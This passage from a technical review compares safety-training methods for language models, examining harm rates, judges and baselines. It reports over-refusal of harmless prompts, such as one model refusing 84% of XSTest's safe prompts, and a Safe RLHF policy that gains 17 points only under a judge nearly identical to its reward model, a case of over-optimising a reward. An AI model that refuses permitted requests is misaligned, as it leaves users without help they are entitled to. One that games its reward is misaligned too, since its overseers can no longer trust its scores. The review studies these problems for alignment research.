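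ThinkSafe needs a model that can already recognise harm when told to look for it. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model with no earlier safety training may lack this ability, in which case it would need an outside teacher or a reward. Refusals without reasoning worked badly for most models. When they removed the reasoning, the safety error of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%.

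Over-refusal varied more with the reward and the data than with the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on immediate refusals with a fixed, perfunctory line of reasoning made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 84% of XSTest's safe prompts. GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's refusal rate on these prompts from 0.4% to 26%. Beacon scores responses to harmful prompts on safety alone. For harmless prompts, it uses the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a needless refusal scores badly because it is useless. With this rule and a KL penalty limited to harmless prompts, Beacon's over-refusal rate on Qwen3-8B was 1.2%, compared with 14.4% without them.

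Restricting the KL penalty to harmless prompts helped both Beacon and ThinkSafe, and an ablation by Niu and colleagues on chat models suggests why. GRPO without a KL penalty made their models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety, because it also pulled the models back towards their old answers to harmful prompts. DPO has the same trade-off because it uses one $\beta$ for every pair.

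Supervised losses can damage abilities as well. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B had a harm rate of 0.5% on HarmBench whether it was trained with NSPO or with W-DOOR, the refusal-training loss of Zhao and colleagues. But W-DOOR reduced the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 75% to 37%, while NSPO did not reduce it.

### Separate limits on harm and refusal

GRPO by itself only maximises reward. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, adds limits to it for a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B. With such models the harmful part of a request may be only in the picture, as when the text asks for steps to perform "this activity" and the image names the activity. Han sets one limit on harmful answers and another on refusals of harmless requests:

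$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_0] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful prompts}}[p_h] \le \varepsilon_h, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless prompts}}[p_r] \le \varepsilon_r$$

A scorer estimates the probability $p_h$ that an answer helps with a harmful request, or the probability $p_r$ that it refuses a harmless one. The reward $r_0$ favours harmless answers to harmful prompts and useful answers to the rest. The limits on $p_h$ and $p_r$ each have their own Lagrange multiplier, which works as in Safe RLHF. Both limits were 10% in the main runs.

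Unlike the costs in Safe RLHF, a probability can't go below zero, so an answer gets no extra credit for being safer than a plain refusal, and the average is close to the share of harmful answers. A limit of 10% still permits about one harmful answer in ten, and these could all concern the same kind of request.

The obvious version of this method failed for two reasons, the first of which was bias in the scorer. If the scorer's average is too high by $b$, the multiplier settles where the true rate is $\varepsilon - b$ instead of the limit $\varepsilon$. A scorer that underestimates harm by 5 points would turn a 10% limit into a 15% one. Han's scorer, a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model, ranked answers well but estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was 2%. With that 16-point bias, meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal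 multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model not to refuse, although it hardly ever refused harmless requests.

Han confirmed the mechanism by distorting a scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising them to the power 0.3, which turns 0.2 into 0.62, drove both multipliers to their maximum of 10. Cubing them, which turns 0.2 into 0.008, made the harm limit inactive. The same reasoning should apply to Safe RLHF and C-DPO, which also compare a learned score's average with a limit. A DPO-style loss on stored labels avoids this problem because it makes no such comparison, though errors in the labels still affect it.

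GRPO's scaling of the scores caused the second failure. On a harmful prompt, both the reward and the penalty measure harm, so the combined score is $1-(1+\lambda)p_h$, where $p_h$ is the answer's harm probability. Two answers with harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 score 0.8 and 0.4 when $\lambda = 0$, and 0 and −2 when $\lambda = 4$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, so the multiplier $\lambda$ has no effect on these updates.

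Han corrected the scorer with about 200 labelled answers for each question and scaled the reward and the penalty separately before adding them. The table gives harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts and refusals on 100 harmless ones. The GRPO results are averages over three runs.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| None, with an instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |
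| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| GRPO with limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GRPO with limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected limits also reduced harm on HADES, a benchmark not used in training, from 28.9% to 12.8%. When Han used the corrected scorer but kept GRPO's ordinary scaling, harm on the main test was 10.2%, no better than without limits. The study shows how to make constrained reinforcement learning work, but not whether it beats a supervised loss, because Han did not train a DPO model.

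### What a limit adds to a fixed loss

A developer can use a limit to state the result they want. The settings of supervised losses, such as $\beta$ in DPO, $\alpha$ in BFPO and $\Delta$ in SafeDPO, affect how cautious a model becomes, but none corresponds to a rate of harm or refusal, so the developer has to train a model, measure it and try again. SafeDPO's over-refusal illustrates this drawback, because its constraint on harm came with no check on refusals.

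A limit also adjusts the penalty on harm during training. Han tried harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% with a second scorer, Jev, which is designed to give accurate probabilities, and measured harm of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% respectively. The model met the 20% limit early, and its multiplier fell back to zero. Fixed weights were harder to choose. A constant weight of 2, the highest value the multiplier reached under the 10% limit, gave 8.1% harm, but a weight of 1.42, the multiplier's final value, gave 12.0%, no better than training without a limit. Huang and colleagues showed that the final weight should be enough in theory for the ideal policy, but Han's runs lasted only 80 steps, which was probably too short to reach that policy.

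Setting a limit does not guarantee that the model will meet it. The limit applies to the scorer's estimates on the training prompts, and under the 5% limit the estimate was still 9% when training stopped. C-DPO shows that a limit can also be imposed without reinforcement learning, and a developer could add a limit on refusals to that method in the same way. In practice the methods differ in speed, because C-DPO needs a whole training run for each adjustment of its multiplier, whereas constrained GRPO adjusts its multiplier after every step.

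The 2026 recipes for two open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), LLM-jp-4 and Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, both use the simpler supervised method, preference training on self-generated pairs. This choice is understandable given the cost, but it gives the developers no direct control over the rate of harm or refusal. These two projects may not represent the largest developers.

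## How judges, baselines and data shape the reported results

The studies' results differ partly because their experiments differed. The table compares ten of the studies. "Own run" means the researchers trained the reinforcement-learning baseline themselves, and "released" means they tested a model another group had published.

| Study | Base model | Preference data | Reinforcement-learning baseline | Judge | Check on needless refusals | Outcome |
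| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | SafeRLHF | PPO without a limit, own run | Released Safe RLHF reward and cost models | None | PPO safer and more helpful than DPO |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | BeaverTails | Beaver-v1, released | The models that labelled the training pairs | None | Beaver-v1 safer, C-DPO more helpful |
| Wachi and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver models, released | GPT-4 | Ordinary prompts | SACPO ahead on both |
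| Huang and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Beaver-v1, released | GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary prompts | MoCAN had the best trade-off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF | PPO with a public reward model, own run; Beaver-v3, released | HarmBench classifier and multiple-choice tests | Ordinary prompts | BFPO at least as safe and more helpful |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe RLHF, own run | Safety benchmarks | General tasks | BFPO ahead of Safe RLHF |
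| Kim and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Safe RLHF, own run | Unified Beaver models, GPT-4, people | XSTest | SafeDPO safer, with more over-refusal |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Not described for DPO | GRPO, own run | Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | GRPO slightly safer than DPO, over-refusal equal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-3B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Safe RLHF, own run | Unified Beaver models, DeepSeek-V4 | None | BSO safer and more helpful |
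| Cherednichenko and Klypa | Eight models | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | None | Attack benchmarks, Flow-Judge | XSTest, OR-Bench | DPO and SafeDPO safest, with the most over-refusal |

Nine of these studies introduced a new method, and Xu and colleagues spent much of theirs improving PPO. In nearly every case, the researchers reported the best results for the method they had worked on. Researchers know how to tune their own method and have less reason to tune the others as carefully, so some of each reported lead may come from better tuning.

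### A judge that resembles the reward model

Kim and colleagues scored their models with two sets of reward and cost models, both released by the group behind Safe RLHF. The main results used the "unified" versions. An appendix used the first-round versions, which had nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as the networks that Safe RLHF had optimised against. With the first-round versions, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.35.

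On the appendix's scale, the best model gets 10 and the worst gets 0, so Safe RLHF's 10 means only that it came first. The next table converts the appendix scores to the scale of the main results, where the fine-tuned starting model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels scores 10.

| Model | Helpfulness, unified judge | Helpfulness, first-round judge | Harmless ratio, unified judge | Harmless ratio, first-round judge |
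| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on pairs with a safe winner | 9.1 | 8.5 | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 2.5 | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 21.0 | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 0.5 | −0.4 | 75.7% | 73.0% |

Changing the judge moved Safe RLHF's result by 17 points and the other models' results by about 2 at most. Kim and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, meaning that the policy learned behaviour that raises its score from one particular reward model but not from other judges. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the only model with a large gain was the one trained against a near-copy of the judge. The ranking on average cost also depended on the judge. Safe RLHF did better under the first-round judge, and SafeDPO did better under the unified one. The harmless ratio hardly changed, and SafeDPO's was higher even under the first-round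 judge.

Part of the shift may instead arise because the unified judge gives careful answers higher scores, since both of the more cautious DPO models also scored slightly higher with it. That could explain a couple of points but not 17. It is less clear that over-optimisation made the Safe RLHF model worse. Showing that would require evidence that the outside score fell during training while the training score kept rising, and Kim and colleagues report only finished models. Safe RLHF was still about as helpful as SafeDPO according to both the unified judge and human ratings. Dai and colleagues had guarded against over-optimisation by using separate scoring models and a small human evaluation to choose a checkpoint. Kim and colleagues don't report doing so, and an earlier checkpoint might have done better.

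The result also casts doubt on the size of PPO's lead in the study by Xu and colleagues, because that study's judges were trained on data from the same annotators as PPO's reward model.

### Judges that count safety as helpfulness

General models such as GPT-4 avoid that problem but tend to mix helpfulness and harmlessness when asked to score them separately. In the SafeDPO tests, one user asked for the best scams for taking people's money. GPT-4 rated a list of eight scams 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, and a reply recommending side jobs and legal investments 8 to 10. The instructions also encourage some mixing in the other direction, since the prompt for scoring harmlessness tells GPT-4 to reward answers that follow the user's instructions and to expect helpful information in answers that are already safe.

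Kim and colleagues also tried three sets of instructions for the GPT-4 judge: their own, those of Dai and colleagues, and those of Huang and colleagues. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each trained model more helpful than the fine-tuned starting model.

| Source of the instructions | DPO on helpfulness labels | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | 38% | 78% | 84% |
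| Dai and colleagues | 59% | 86% | 92% |
| Huang and colleagues | 47% | 68% | 92% |

The model trained purely for helpfulness came last with all three sets of instructions, although it had scored far higher than the others on the unified reward model. SafeDPO led Safe RLHF by 6 points with two sets of instructions and by 24 with the third. One example suggests how the instructions can change the gap. When a user wanted to punch a sloppy colleague, both models said that violence was wrong and that the user should talk to the colleague. With the instructions of Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 gave Safe RLHF's reply 1 for helpfulness and SafeDPO's 9, but with those of Kim and colleagues it gave Safe RLHF's 10 and SafeDPO's 9.

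Comparing helpfulness only on prompts where both models answered safely removes part of the bias. Over all prompts, GPT-5.1 preferred SafeDPO to Safe RLHF on helpfulness by 66% to 34%. When both answers were safe, SafeDPO's lead fell from 32 points to 19, and its lead over DPO trained for helpfulness fell from 69 points to 25.

Unlike every automatic judge, the human raters found the fine-tuned starting model the most helpful, mainly because their instructions counted harmful answers as helpful. Kim and colleagues say that PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, often labels the safe answer as both safer and more helpful. That can't be true of the dataset as a whole, because training with DPO on its helpfulness labels made the model less safe. The form of the question may also matter. The raters' results record only whether each answer was helpful, whereas a reward model gives a graded score, so a short,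 plain answer to a dangerous question can count as helpful and still get a low score for quality.

### How the baselines were run

Kim and colleagues used the published settings for Safe RLHF but cut the batch size to 8 to fit in memory. Smaller batches make the estimate of average cost noisier, and the Lagrange multiplier depends on that estimate. In the C-DPO study, the standard deviation of cost across answers was about 10 for Beaver-v1, which gives an average over 8 answers a standard error of 3.5, compared with 0.9 for an average over 128. Xu and colleagues had also found that larger batches improve PPO. Kim and colleagues don't make clear whether 8 was the total batch size or the number on each of their 16 processors, which would give 128. If 8 was the total, the change probably hurt Safe RLHF and could help explain why its results varied so much more between random seeds.

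Safe RLHF was also at a disadvantage because it was trained for one round instead of three. Even so, training doesn't appear to have failed, because the cost model rated 89.0% of its answers safe, close to the 90.6% in the RePO study by Peng and colleagues. GPT-4's ratings differed much more between the two studies, which used different prompts. It rated 96.6% of Safe RLHF's answers safe in one study and 51.2% in the other.

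Kim and colleagues tested the released SACPO and P-SACPO models instead of retraining them. This avoids the risk of a bad rerun, since the methods' developers chose those models themselves. But the released models did not start from the fine-tuned model that SafeDPO and Safe RLHF shared. That shared model had already trained for three passes on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which makes its answers more like those in the dataset. Xu and colleagues found that DPO benefits from this similarity, so the difference in starting models may favour SafeDPO. It could also raise or lower over-refusal.

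MoCAN is the most doubtful baseline. Huang and colleagues had found that its safety rose about as much as their calculation predicted. In the rerun, it barely responded to its multiplier:

| Method | Multiplier | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 40.5% | 5.97 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 40.1% | 6.51 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 45.1% | 6.02 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 49.8% | 5.97 |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 48.4% | 5.35 |
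| PeCAN | 1.0 | 87.9% | 0.85 |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 90.6% | 0.61 |

Increasing MoCAN's multiplier 20-fold made it only 9 points safer and no less helpful. Kim and colleagues used the official code and the multipliers from the original paper, so they didn't treat MoCAN worse than the other methods. Still, they didn't try larger multipliers, and their results are weak evidence of how well MoCAN can do. PeCAN's results also depend on the set-up. It became fairly safe in Kim and colleagues' tests, but had almost no effect on Llama 3 8B when Wei and colleagues tested it.

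SafeDPO had a small advantage because Kim and colleagues tried several safety margins and scored them with the same judges they used for the main comparison. This probably matters little, since the margin hardly affected SafeDPO's safety.

### Reruns by other groups

The most neutral comparisons are between two methods that the researchers didn't invent. Only one such test in the table covers both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Nguyen and colleagues trained both as baselines for BSO. On Llama-3.2-3B, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, they describe SafeDPO's harmlessness as relatively strong and Safe RLHF's as intermediate, which agrees with Kim and colleagues. But Nguyen and colleagues give the results only as points on a graph and don't report the baselines' settings. Their starting models were also instruction-tuned releases, and Safe RLHF had failed on such models in the study by Niu and colleagues.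 That study and one by Chen and colleagues are the other two neutral tests, but they help less. Chen and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, which sets no limit on harm.

Safe RLHF worked better in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which uses it as a baseline for another reinforcement-learning method.

| Training | Average reward | Average cost | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
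| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2.78 | −0.57 | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.05 | −2.97 | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The paper's method, PbCRL | 4.22 | −3.03 | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Safe RLHF unexpectedly earned more reward than PPO. A safety constraint can't raise the maximum attainable reward, so either PPO ended well below that maximum or the reward model used for testing gives safe answers higher scores. The paper's explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness increase together in language models, unlike speed and safety in robots. This is true when a judge marks harmful answers as unhelpful, but the two conflict in the PKU-SafeRLHF labels whenever the unsafe answer is the more helpful one. The comparison includes no supervised method, so it shows only that other groups can get good results from Safe RLHF.

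*MidPO* (2025), which proposes a rival to Safe RLHF, presents two examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. In one, Safe RLHF was too cautious with a safe request, and in the other it gave harmful content in response to an unsafe one. Two chosen examples don't show how often either error occurs.

### One dataset behind most of the results

Eight of the ten studies in the table trained on some version of PKU-SafeRLHF, and a ninth used the related BeaverTails dataset. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate data. If the annotators had an unusual idea of harm, every method would learn it, and judges trained on the same labels would score the resulting models highly.

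The dataset may also suit some base models better than others. Alpaca models wrote the answers in the full release, and several of the supervised methods did well on Alpaca-7B. A Mistral or Gemma model learns from answers it would be less likely to write. Nobody has isolated this effect, but results on other base models vary widely. With DPO on this data, Mistral-7B's safety rate on AdvBench ranged from 45% in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* to 100% in the BFPO study, and the larger Mistral NeMo reached 90% in the Suan study. The judges may explain some of this variation, since Llama Guard 3 scored the 45% result and the HarmBench classifier scored the 100% result.

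As a check, Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained all eight models on a different dataset, HH-RLHF, and again found that Suan gave the most helpful answers, followed by IPO, DPO and SafeDPO. But each score equals the same model's score after PKU-SafeRLHF training multiplied by a constant, which is 0.92 for Suan, 0.90 for IPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.84 for SafeDPO. All 32 scores fit this pattern to the second decimal place. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. It could be an error in preparing the table, but until someone explains it, the table isn't evidence that the ranking holds on other data, and the study's other figures need independent confirmation.

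### Why IPO beat DPO in one study and trailed it in another

In the BFPO study, the IPO model gave harmless answers to 90% of prompts designed to elicit harm, and the DPO model to 40%. In the Suan study, attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the IPO model and 6% against the DPO model, which corresponds to harmless rates of 74% and 94%. The two studies' results therefore differ much more for DPO (54 points) than for IPO (16 points).

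| Difference | BFPO study | Suan study | Evidence on its effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference data | Half general helpfulness, half safety | Safety only | Tested for DPO, not for IPO |
| IPO's $\beta$ | 0.01 | Published default | Tested only on BFPO, a related loss |
| Starting model | Fine-tuned on conversations and safety data | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Untested |
| Base model | Mistral-7B | Eight others | Varied within the Suan study |
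| Trained weights | One layer in each block | LoRA on compressed weights | LoRA tested without compression |

The data mix explains DPO's result. When Zhang and colleagues trained DPO on the safety data alone, its score rose from 40% to 97%, close to the Suan figure. They didn't run IPO on that data, so their results don't show whether IPO would have stayed ahead. IPO had no advantage on their red-teaming data.

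The choice of $\beta$ is a likely cause of IPO's 16-point safety gap. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut safety by 14 points with the BFPO loss, which has the same squared form. A similar drop would account for most of IPO's gap, but neither study varied $\beta$ for IPO.

The starting model could also affect the results, because a squared loss with a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that model and so preserves much of its safety or lack of safety. Zhang and colleagues included safety data in fine-tuning, whereas in the Suan study 42% of attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded before preference training.

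The base model greatly affects IPO's safety, but DPO was safer on average on all eight models. With identical data and settings, attacks succeeded against IPO 11% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 34% on OLMo 3. IPO did better than DPO in only one of the 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark, Mistral NeMo on Malicious Instruct. LoRA is unlikely to explain IPO's weaker results, because IPO still scored 94% when Zhang and colleagues trained it with LoRA.

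An experiment to separate the remaining causes would need only 16 training runs on one base model. The runs would cover every combination of loss (DPO or IPO), kind of starting model, kind of data, and $\beta$ (0.01 or 0.1). None of the studies in the table ran this experiment.
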